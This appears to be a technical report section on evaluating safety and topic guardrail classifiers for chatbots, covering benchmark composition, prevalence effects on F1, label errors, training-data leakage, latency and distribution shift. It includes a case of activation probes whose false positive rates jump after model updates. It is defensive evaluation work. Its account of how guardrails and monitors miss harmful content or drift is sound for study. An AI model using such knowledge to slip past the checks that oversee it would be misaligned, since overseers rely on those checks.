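*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's moderation set. Its texts come from web pages and language models, and each has a yes-or-no label for each of eight categories, such as hate and self-harm. The researchers also tested their classifier on real users' messages but kept those private. They reported AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and so needs no threshold. Later researchers usually merge the eight categories into one. For example, *PolyGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard model for 17 languages, counts a text as unsafe if any category applies.

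*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces WildGuardTest, a set of 1,725 prompts, each paired with a chatbot's response. Language models wrote both. The prompts include jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound harmful. Three people judged whether each prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the chatbot had refused, and the majority decided each label.

Some newer sets are translations or extensions of these. According to *Exstill* (2026), PolyGuardPrompts is WildGuardTest in 17 languages, so any mistaken labels probably carried over. Others are new collections. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generated texts from the written policies of eight fields. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems on clearly harmful and clearly harmless messages. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models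 on prompts, final answers and the reasoning that some models write before answering.

| Test set | Source of the texts | Source of the labels | Share unsafe | Measures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set | Web pages and language models | People, using OpenAI's definitions | 31% of 1,680 | AUPRC at first, now usually F1 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | Language models | Majority of three people | 44% of 1,725 | F1 |
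| WildGuardTest, responses | Language models | Majority of three people | 17% of 1,725 | F1 |
| Poly-Guard | Language models | Instructions given to those models | About half of over 100,000 | F1, recall, false positive rate |
| BELLS-O, messages | People, older test sets and a language model | The researchers | 79% of 1,400 | Recall, false positive rate, delay, cost |
| TRACE, prompts | An older set of attacks, and real users | Majority of three language models | 57% of 1,993 | F1, both error rates |

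A classifier tends to do best on texts labelled under its own developer's definitions. OpenAI's classifier, described by Markov and colleagues, beat Google's Perspective API on OpenAI's dataset, but Perspective did better on four of the five categories in a dataset from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed Perspective.

### Why F1 scores from different sets can't be compared

F1 depends on the share of unsafe texts in the test set as well as on the classifier. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F,

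F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)F)

The next table applies this formula to a classifier that catches 80% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The last column gives the F1 of a program that blocks everything. Most of the shares come from counts that Liu and colleagues published with their calibration study.

| Test set | Share unsafe | F1 of the classifier | F1 of blocking everything |
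|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (real messages to a public chatbot) | 13% | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 17% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 31% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 44% | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TRACE, prompts | 57% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench, prompts | 100% | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row, yet its F1 ranges from 0.64 to 0.89. In live traffic with 1% unsafe messages, its F1 would be 0.14.

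Hu dealt with this by using equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts from each collection. That removes the effect of prevalence, but some sets are still harder than others, and a classifier that blocks everything still gets an F1 of 0.67. Two classifiers' F1 scores are only comparable if they were measured on the same texts.

When unsafe texts are rare, a few errors can change the result a lot. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a test on 945 chatbot replies, of which 6.5% were harmful. Fifteen more false positives and one more missed harmful reply lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568, although the false positive rate rose by less than two percentage points.

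### Over-blocking and under-blocking in TRACE

Two models with nearly equal F1 scores can make opposite errors, even on the same texts. On TRACE's final answers, Llama Guard 2 scored 0.634 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.629. Wu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 blocked safe texts at a much higher rate than it missed unsafe ones, while Llama Guard 4 did the reverse.

With 45% of the answers unsafe, a model could score an F1 of 0.63 by blocking 86% of safe answers and missing 5% of unsafe ones, or by blocking 7% of safe answers and missing 50% of unsafe ones. These are calculated examples, but Llama Guard 4's score and the direction of its errors imply that it missed between 35% and 54% of unsafe answers.

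| Guard model | F1 on prompts | F1 on final answers | Higher error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | About equal on prompts |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | About equal on answers |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.87 | 0.81 | Misses |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.86 | 0.70 | Misses |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.66 | Misses |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.70 | 0.63 | False positives |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.67 | 0.63 | Misses |
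| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.60 | 0.58 | False positives |
| *Blocking everything* | *0.73* | *0.62* | *False positives* |

Six of the 18 models had a lower F1 on prompts than a program that blocks everything. PolyGuard 8B missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly blocked 9.1% of safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard 8B missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly blocked 14.8% of safe ones, which would be far too many for most clients.

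Most of TRACE's labels come from language models. People labelled an item only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its label. The safe and unsafe prompts also came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

Some developers combine benchmark results in a way that no client could reproduce. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates the model's average F1 using whichever mode did better on each test, but a client has to choose one mode before knowing what users will write.

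How often a classifier flags harmless messages also depends on which safe texts are chosen for the test. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline messages, and Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode flagged none of their 300 harmless ones. *Exstill* reports that two smaller Qwen3Guard models and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 17.8–29.2% of PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A newer guard model flagged 9.8%, less than half the rate of Qwen3Guard 4B, though their scores for detecting harm were within a point of each other.

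### Poly-Guard and written policies

To test guard models against rules that organisations publish, Kang and colleagues collected over 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law and education, and used GPT-4o to extract more than 1,000 rules. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote texts that broke each rule, and a second prompt turned these into acceptable texts on the same subject. A model that reacts only to the subject will flag both versions.

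The finance rules cover matters such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. These are the results for some of the 19 systems tested. The false positive rates are calculated from the published recall and F1, assuming exactly half the texts were safe.

| System | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86.0% | 0.904 | 4% |
| WildGuard | 77.1% | 0.865 | 1% |
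| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8% | 0.646 | 74% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 53.0% | 0.641 | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 0.585 | 47% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 9.1% | 0.166 | Under 1% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0 | Unknown |

Azure's service probably caught nothing because its categories cover harms such as hate and violence, which a polite request for help with money laundering doesn't involve. A bank that chose a service for its results on hate speech could easily miss this gap. Llama Guard 2 caught nearly as much as Granite Guardian but apparently also flagged about three-quarters of the acceptable texts.

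The labels are reliable only if the generating models followed their instructions. If a model was told to break a rule but didn't, a guard model that correctly passed the text would be marked as having missed a violation. The set also tests only for harmful requests, so a bank would still need to test whether its classifier blocks harmless off-topic requests, such as one for a limerick.

Kang and colleagues tested models on single requests and whole conversations in programming and cybersecurity. After they excluded five models that did very badly, 12 of the remaining 14 had a higher F1 on conversations in programming, and 13 did in cybersecurity. The average gain was over five points. The researchers attribute it to the extra context, which can reveal what a user intends, but longer text also gives a classifier more chances to find a telling phrase. The comparison didn't include finance.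 A client should test its classifier on the kind of input it will receive after launch, whether that is one message or the conversation so far.

### Perspective API as a measuring instrument

For years, researchers measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another one.

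*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API. Of these, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, often as a baseline for other classifiers. Another 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. The survey found three main problems with relying on Perspective.

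Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier without providing version numbers that researchers could cite. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. Toxicity classifiers need updates because slurs and coded language change, but without version numbers nobody can tell whether a language model's score improved because the language model changed or because the classifier did.

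Some researchers used toxicity scores from Jigsaw's Perspective to measure hate speech or political incivility, although Jigsaw defined toxicity as rudeness "likely to make people leave a discussion". On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 against human judgements of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Jigsaw had also normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic, so they weren't probabilities of toxicity in real traffic.

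Researchers have used Jigsaw's Perspective circularly. They labelled training data with it, trained models on those labels, then used it again to grade the results. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Under circular grading, a new classifier that corrected this mistake would have scored lower than one that copied it.

The evidence for silent retraining is the strongest because researchers measured its effect directly. Hartmann and colleagues say their account of the circular use rests on qualitative evidence. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published more about its system than competitors did.

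The team has released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier's scores with these, but can't use them to score new texts. OpenAI's moderation service is an obvious replacement, but its model can also change if the client chooses the "latest" setting. A client that uses any hosted service should therefore test it on a fixed set of its own labelled messages and record the date and model version of each test.

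### A test set for one client

Public datasets can help a client shortlist classifiers, but they contain few messages like those its users will send. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows a useful way to organise a test. It used separate sets of posts from the social network Bluesky, with 1,000 random posts to test detection in ordinary traffic, 1,000 that resembled moderated posts to look for harm the existing system had missed, and 1,000 from verified organisations to measure false positives.

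A health ministry could do the same with five groups of messages. It could take ordinary questions from its helpline records and near-domain questions from other departments' inboxes. Complaints staff could supply angry messages with personal details removed. In this example, which uses invented results, the ministry tests its whole input check and counts a message as blocked if either classifier flags it.

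| Group and example | Correct action | Messages | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in-domain: "How do I claim for new glasses?" | Pass | 600 | 6 | 1% | 0.5–2.2% |
| Near-domain: "Which private health insurer is cheapest?" | Block | 200 | 70 | 35% | 29–42% |
| Plainly off-topic: "Write a limerick about a goat." | Block | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.8–5.0% |
| Toxic: a threat against a named adviser | Block | 200 | 10 | 5% | 2.7–9.0% |
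| Angry but legitimate: "You idiots have lost my bloody claim again." | Pass | 200 | 50 | 25% | 19–31% |

The check classifies 1,260 of the 1,400 messages correctly, so a supplier could advertise 90% accuracy. But it blocks a quarter of the angry complaints and misses more than a third of the near-domain questions. The ministry could raise the overall accuracy just by adding more requests for limericks to the test.

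The high error rate on angry complaints probably calls for a change to the toxicity classifier or its threshold, and the one on near-domain questions for a clearer description of the domain. The ministry should also record which classifier blocked each message. It should put the near-domain questions it wants the chatbot to answer in a separate group, because otherwise a classifier could score well by blocking everything near the edge of the domain.

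### How many messages are enough?

If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Qwen3Guard made no errors on Waibl and colleagues' 300 harmless messages, but its true false positive rate could still be about 1%. Although the researchers ran the test five times, repeating it on the same messages reveals little about how the classifier handles other messages. To support a false positive rate of 0.1%, a client would need about 3,000 legitimate messages without an error.

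*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42%, based on one error in 238 harmless cases. With a sample this small, the true rate could be about 2%. That estimate assumes the cases are independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 questions from different people.

Measuring recall on random traffic takes far more messages. If 0.5% of messages are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five. Even if the classifier catches all five, the formula gives

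1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

so it could still be missing 45% of toxic messages. Finding 300 toxic messages by random sampling would mean labelling about 60,000. Rare categories are harder still. In Markov and colleagues' random sample of messages to OpenAI's services, only 0.09% involved self-harm, or about one in 1,100.

The ministry should therefore measure false positives on random messages and recall on a separate, deliberately collected group. That group shouldn't come only from messages the classifier has flagged, because it would then leave out every message the classifier missed. Staff reports, keyword searches and a second classifier can help find those.

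To compare two classifiers, the ministry should run both on the same messages and look at the ones where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 12 messages, and the first classifier is right on eight and the second on four. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 39% of the time, so the ministry would have little reason to prefer the first.

### Label errors

Labeling mistakes matter most when the classifier's own errors are rare. Suppose that five of 1,000 random messages are toxic and that staff mistakenly label 1% of the other 995 as toxic. The test set then has about 15 messages labeled toxic, ten of them wrongly. A perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of only 33%.

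Public test sets also contain disputed labels. WildGuardTest's annotators had an agreement score of 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A lead of one or two F1 points on this set could easily come from disputed labels.

A classifier can disagree with a benchmark's labels without either being wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined its system's disagreements with the WildGuardTest labels. Many arose because one safe-or-unsafe verdict had to stand in for three separate labels, as when a chatbot refuses a request and then helps anyway. Others came from differences between safety policies. *PolyGuard* used GPT-4o to label two other test sets twice, once under each of two policies, which produced two sets of "correct" answers.

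Markov and colleagues looked for mislabelled training examples by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half and using it to score the other. They flagged every example where the model and the label disagreed, then checked a random portion. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged examples. Rao and colleagues inspected WildGuardTest labels that disagreed with GPT-4's verdicts, a check that misses any mistake GPT-4 shared with the annotators. A client can check its test set in a similar way, but it should also recheck some messages where the classifier and the label agree.

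For a small set, two staff members can label every message separately, settle their differences, and add their reasons to the written rule.

### Leakage from training data

A test overstates a classifier's accuracy if the classifier was trained on the test messages. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers had planned to test it on PL-Guard, a set of 900 texts (unrelated to the system of the same name that applies policies with formal logic). They searched for identical texts, found 899 of the 900 in their training data, and dropped the set from their evaluation.

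Searching the training data for exact copies of test messages misses reworded ones. *StepGuard* (2026) used embeddings to find the most similar training instruction for each test instruction. At least 99.7% of test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to their nearest match. A client can read the closest pairs in its own data and remove any with the same meaning. It should also keep all messages from one user or template together, in either the training data or the test data.

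Tests by outside researchers can have the same weakness. TRACE's unsafe prompts came from S-Eval, a collection also used to train Octopus, one of the 18 guard models tested. Octopus may therefore have had an advantage over the other 17.

A classifier can gain a subtler advantage when a related model writes the test messages. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful messages and easily outperformed the other systems, but an uncensored Mistral model had written some of those messages. After a different model paraphrased them, the small Mistral model's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates changed little. A client that generates test messages should use a model unrelated to the classifiers it is comparing.

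Choosing a threshold on the test set also makes the classifier look better than it is. The ministry needs one set of messages for adjusting the classifier and another only for the final test.

### Latency

Benchmarks should measure a classifier's delay alongside its errors. In Waibl and colleagues' test of harmful messages, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% and took 0.19 seconds per message. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, not a significant difference, but took 0.72 seconds. Across all the moderation systems, the median specialised one was about five times as fast as the median general-purpose one. Some of that gap arose because the timings for models run on the researchers' own hardware excluded network delays. Among systems accessed over the internet, the specialised ones were about three times as fast.

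The ministry should measure the time from a message's arrival to the verdict, on its own equipment and at its busiest hour. It should look at the median and at the slowest 5% of checks, which are the ones users will notice. If its two input classifiers run at the same time, the total delay is that of the slower one.

Some checks will produce no verdict. Waibl and colleagues excluded such cases from their rates, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* also grades a model only on the texts for which the model gives a usable verdict. A live chat system still has to pass or block the message, so the ministry should choose which it will do in these cases and count the result as correct or wrong like any other.

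## Why do results change when real users arrive?

A classifier's measured error rates apply to messages like those in its test set. Before launch, a health ministry's test messages come from helpline records, staff and language models, but real users misspell words, paste in whole letters and ask about a scheme the government announced that morning. A difference between development data and live traffic that can change a classifier's performance is called distribution shift.

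### Wording, prevalence and the meaning of the label

Real users may word their messages differently from the test questions or ask about different subjects. The ministry may have tested its classifier on questions like "Does the scheme cover hearing aids?", while a real user writes "mum needs new 1s both ears who pays". Users also bring up things that did not exist when the developers collected their data. In *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) give the example of someone asking a mattress shop's chatbot how it would deliver during a lockdown. All four chatbot platforms they tested mistook this for a question about whether the shop delivered to a particular postcode. These differences can raise or lower recall and the false positive rate.

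Prevalence, the share of messages that are unacceptable, can change while the messages themselves stay much the same. If a newspaper prints a limerick written by the ministry's chatbot, thousands of people may ask for their own. As long as their requests resemble the off-topic messages in the test set, recall and the false positive rate hold steady, and precision rises with prevalence. At launch, though, precision usually falls, because development data tends to contain a much larger share of unacceptable messages than live traffic does.

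The label's meaning changes when the client changes its rules. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the topic-relevance classifier correctly blocked 80 and wrongly blocked 45. Suppose 30 of those 80 asked about private health insurance, and the ministry now wants its chatbot to answer such questions.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic messages | 100 | 70 |
| Correct blocks | 80 | 50 |
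| False positives | 45 | 75 |
| Precision | 64% | 40% |
| Recall | 80% | 71% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 8% |

Results can change even when every message and every score stays the same, for example if a supplier redefines its categories. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) left successive releases of Meta's Llama Guard out of its main comparisons because the list of harms had changed between releases.

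The remedy depends on what has changed. Unfamiliar wording requires new training examples, while a change only in how common off-topic or toxic messages are may need just a new threshold. If the rules change, some of the old labels become wrong, and retraining on them would reinforce the mistakes.

### A self-harm detector trained on Reddit

All three changes occurred at once for a detector built at IBM. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained it on posts from two Reddit forums, SuicideWatch and one for teenagers. They labelled every SuicideWatch post as self-harm and every post from the teenagers' forum as not self-harm. The detector used BERT to turn each post into numbers and a small neural network to classify it. Its F1 was 97.07% on about 4,000 posts held back from training.

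The researchers then ran the detector on 20,000 texts from IBM's internal logs of language model use, which included users' prompts and the models' answers. Accuracy rose from 97.15% to 99.35%, but precision fell from 98.13% to 30.19% and recall from 96.03% to 35.96%.

The paper gives only percentages, but they are consistent with logs containing 89 self-harm texts, of which the detector caught 32, while wrongly flagging 74 other texts. The F1 should therefore be 32.8%. The paper prints 16.42%, almost exactly half, probably because somebody left out the factor of 2 in the formula. The detector's accuracy of 99.35% is lower than the 99.56% that a program would have scored by flagging nothing.

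About half of the Reddit posts were labelled self-harm, compared with 0.45% of the log texts. The first row below shows what would have happened if prevalence had changed but the detector had kept its error rates from Reddit.

| | Caught, of 89 | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the Reddit error rates | 85 | 352 | 20% | 96% |
| Original detector | 32 | 74 | 30% | 36% |
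| Retrained detector | 83 | 18 | 82% | 93% |

The fall in prevalence alone more than explains the fall in precision. The detector's false positive rate was lower on the logs (0.37%) than on Reddit (1.77%), although Zhang and Ren blame "a high level of false refusal" in their abstract. Its recall, however, fell. Since the detector flagged a smaller share of both harmful and harmless texts, it may have given log texts lower scores. A lower threshold might then have caught some of the harmful texts it missed, but Zhang and Ren report results at only one threshold.

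The labeling method had changed too. Reddit posts were labeled by forum, so a lonely or despairing post in SuicideWatch counted as self-harm even if it didn't mention self-harm. For the logs, five people judged each text. A detector could do very well on the Reddit test by telling the two forums apart, but that is little help with a log full of unrelated requests.

Zhang and Ren suspected that part of the problem was a difference between human and machine writing. To test this, they used T5, a language model, to paraphrase the Reddit test posts, then ran the original detector on the paraphrases. Recall fell from 96.03% to 69.85%, while the false positive rate barely changed. They argue that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, because more than 98% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original posts.

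High similarity is weak evidence that a paraphrase preserves the original's meaning. In one example, the writer of a long, angry post feels alone and wants to meet people. The paraphrase keeps the anger but leaves out the loneliness, and the detector no longer flags it, although its similarity to the original is 0.91. Some of the lost recall may therefore come from missing content rather than machine style.

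### Can the retrained detector's score be trusted?

To repair the detector, Zhang and Ren ran it on the logs and had people check the texts it flagged. They added a selection of the false positives to the training data as a third category, "neutral", alongside the two kinds of Reddit post. The new detector had an F1 of 87.37% on the 20,000 log texts.

The researchers don't say whether they kept those 20,000 texts out of the retraining data. Any overlap was probably a small share of the training set. A balanced set of 40,000 texts in three categories needs about 13,000 neutral ones. At a false positive rate of 0.37%, the original detector would have had to process about 3.6 million log texts to produce that many, and it produced only 74 from the test set. But those 74 are the kind of text the researchers were looking for, so if the test texts were in the retraining pool, the new detector may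 have trained on those 74 with the correct labels.

Overlap of this kind could explain the drop in false positives from 74 to 18, but not the jump in recall. The paper describes adding only false positives from the logs, which are examples of what not to flag. The new detector still caught at least 51 self-harm texts that the old one had missed, which a search through the old detector's flags could not have found. Converting three categories back into a yes-or-no verdict may have lowered the effective threshold, but Zhang and Ren do not explain the jump.

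They also kept only log texts on which all five annotators agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Bazaid and Zubiaga's classifiers made far more mistakes on comments that annotators disagreed about than on those they all labeled the same way, so both versions of the self-harm detector would probably do worse on unfiltered logs. The filter may also have made self-harm rarer in the test (0.45%) than in the full logs, because people are more likely to disagree about a bleak joke than about a request for programming help.

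On two public test sets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, the retrained detector had high accuracy but low precision, recall and F1. Zhang and Ren blame the test sets, which contain few self-harm texts and some doubtful labels. The detector may also work well only on text similar to IBM's logs, so a client buying a classifier "trained on real traffic" should ask where that traffic came from.

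### ToxicChat

In 2023, developers had plenty of abusive online comments to train on but few real messages to chatbots. For *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an early open-weight chatbot, over two weeks that spring. They judged 7.1% of the messages toxic, including jailbreaks meant to make the chatbot produce toxic text.

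To save labour, the researchers automatically labelled a message non-toxic if Perspective API scored it below about 0.04. They labelled the rest by hand and tested classifiers only on these hand-labelled messages, about 13% of which are toxic.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, threshold 0.7 | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service in 2023 | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
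| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa trained on six older collections together | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on abuse of earlier chatbots | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

The best of the older collections was the one that also came from conversations with chatbots. Training on all six together gave a lower F1 than training on that one alone, so more data did not make up for data of the wrong kind. However, the model trained on ToxicChat had a large advantage because its training and test messages came from the same website in the same two weeks and the same people labelled them, so it might do much worse on messages to a ministry.

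Perspective's recall was only 2.7% partly because of the threshold used, which its website recommended. In a trial on 720 messages, a much lower threshold of 0.04 missed only one of 48 toxic messages. But nearly 39% of the messages in the first batch scored above 0.04, so that threshold would have been impractical for blocking. The scores gave some indication of toxicity in chats, but no threshold separated toxic messages well from the rest.

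The definitions of toxicity also differed. Jigsaw defined it as rudeness, while many of the toxic messages to Vicuna were polite requests for something offensive. Perspective could therefore have measured rudeness perfectly and still had low recall on ToxicChat. It caught only 1.2% of the jailbreaks.

These scores describe the classifiers of 2023 and are a poor guide to current guard models, which developers often train on prompts to chatbots.

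### Evidence from older topic classifiers

There is much less evidence about how topic-relevance classifiers' results change at launch. No published study appears to report the same classifier's precision and recall on both its development data and labelled live traffic. The available results either compare different test sets or come from live traffic alone.

The most useful older evidence is HINT3, a dataset from three live chatbots that matched messages to lists of intents. Experts studied past queries, then wrote training messages that tried to imitate users. The test messages were the first ones real users sent over 15 days. Arora and colleagues tested four commercial or open-source platforms and a fine-tuned BERT model. The last column shows the best result at a threshold so low that the systems rejected few messages.

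| Chatbot | Training messages | Test messages | Share out of scope | In-scope messages given the right intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | 328 | 397 | 42% | 73.5% |
| Fitness supplements | 600 | 991 | 54% | 84.0% |
| Online games | 471 | 983 | 72% | 66.5% |

Similar systems classified over 90% of in-scope messages correctly on datasets written by crowdworkers, such as CLINC150. Real users account for only some of the gap, because the games chatbot also had only about eight training messages for each of its 59 intents, far fewer than CLINC150 provides. To separate the effect of real users from the effect of having less training data, the researchers would have needed a second test set written by the same experts.

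The systems depended heavily on particular phrasings. When the researchers removed training messages that meant the same as others, BERT's accuracy on the mattress shop's in-scope messages fell from 73.5% to 57.1%, even though the remaining examples still covered the same intents.

Out-of-scope messages were also far more common than the 1% or 10% in this report's invented examples. Most weren't obviously unrelated to the chatbot's purpose. For instance, people asked the supplements shop whether a diabetic could take a product, which concerned its business but matched no intent on its list. The annotators also marked messages as out of scope if they mixed languages or used a non-Latin script. A ministry that defines its domain narrowly could end up treating a large share of its ordinary users as off-topic.

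IBM tested its own out-of-scope detector on HINT3 and ten other test sets. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the detector caught an average of 79.3% of out-of-scope messages across all the sets, but 54.9% on the three from live chatbots. The share of in-scope messages that got the right intent was 86.4% across all the sets and 69.4% on those three.

A classifier that treated "out of scope" as one more intent caught 92.8% of unsupported requests within the chatbot's subject, which resembled its training examples, but only 32.7% of requests from other domains. IBM's method, which compares a message with its nearest training examples, caught 80.8% of the unsupported requests within the subject and 71.4% of those from other domains. Requests from other domains are usually easier to detect, but a classifier can still miss them if its developers collected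 only the harder examples from within the subject.

Before releasing the new detector to customers, IBM ran it for months on a random 10% of live traffic. For more than 85% of messages, confidence in the top intent changed by less than 10%. This reassured customers whose chatbots depended on those scores, but the check measured agreement with the previous detector, so it would have missed errors that both detectors made.

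### Evidence from newer chatbots

A recent test at JPMorgan shows how hard it can be to filter real off-topic messages. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built an off-topic filter for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They trained it on 250 acceptable questions from real users and 250 generated off-topic ones. A classifier trained on such data can learn to tell real text from generated text, which is useless once real users send the off-topic messages too.

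The researchers tried to remove that clue. One language model generated off-topic messages, and another compared a generated message with a real one, guessed which was which, and gave reasons. A further step used those reasons to rewrite the first model's instructions to make its next messages look more like real ones. The cycle repeated until further changes brought little improvement or the number of rounds reached a set limit.

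The test set contained 200 real messages that people had labelled, 46 of them off-topic. The paper reports accuracy and an F1 averaged over the two labels, and readers can work out approximate counts from these figures.

| Filter | Accuracy | Off-topic blocked, of 46 | Acceptable blocked, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the improved examples | 76% | About 22 | About 24 |
| Small model trained on examples from a single pass | 73% | About 2 | About 11 |
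| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 72% | About 2 | About 12 |
| Passing everything | 77% | 0 | 0 |

With more realistic generated messages, a filter that had been nearly useless caught almost half of the off-topic messages. But about half of its blocks were mistakes, and it blocked roughly 15% of acceptable questions. The same method worked much better for detecting prompt injection in another of the bank's systems, where it was 95% accurate.

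GPT-5.2 did far worse than the much weaker GPT-4o mini, which caught 99% of generated off-topic messages in the Singapore results. The comparison is imperfect because the bank's annotators may have applied a stricter rule than GPT-5.2's prompt expressed, another language model wrote that prompt, and the sample had only 46 messages. Still, a client that had seen only the Singapore figures would not have expected a language model to miss nearly everything. Lakara and colleagues don't report how their filter did on generated messages, so the size of its drop on real ones is unknown.

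Chua and colleagues give no live error rates for the Singapore classifiers, but they report that clients in their internal user studies typically chose thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. The scores were well calibrated on generated data, half of which was off-topic. If 5% of a client's live messages are off-topic and nothing else has changed, a message that scores 0.5 has only a 5% chance of being off-topic. A client using that threshold might block some messages that are almost certainly legitimate.

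For Uber, by contrast, Pal and colleagues report lower rates of both kinds of error in production than on their PAGE benchmark. But PAGE contains many deliberately difficult messages, so the rates may be lower only because real traffic is easier to classify.

*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for its guardrail on a test set built to defeat it. The paper warns against reading these as the rates for live traffic, which it says are unknown.

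The British government has published more about the launch of its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, than most organisations publish about theirs. The system uses a language model to sort questions into kinds, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer. *DSIT*, the Government Digital Service's official record of the system, reports that the team measured precision and recall for the classification components, but it does not give the values, which a client would want.

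In a web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some users phrased questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence, and some of these users got no answer. The team then let the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. The answer rate for in-scope questions is now 88%. The other 12% aren't necessarily all false positives of a scope check, since the system may have failed to find the right guidance for some of them.

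The chatbot became available in the government's app in March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that in the following weeks it handled more than 15,000 questions with "the same level of performance" as in the latest pilot. This is encouraging, and a pilot with real users plausibly predicts a launch better than generated messages do. But overall performance could stay the same even if the scope check became stricter or looser.

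### When an update to the chatbot changes the classifier

Some classifiers can fail even if users and rules stay the same. A probe takes the chatbot's activations as input, so replacing the chatbot's model changes that input. Shire and Kim measured the effect on probes that detect harmful prompts. They trained each probe on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. Then they replaced the model and scored the same test prompts again with the same probe and threshold.

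They made 18 such comparisons, covering 16 updates to public models. In ten, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. The largest rise came when the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. The probe flagged 1.01% of harmless prompts before the update and 15.12% after it, while its ROC-AUC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911.

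ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and the update moved the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction. If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies about 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations keeps the scores in the same order, but the threshold is then only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, so it flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

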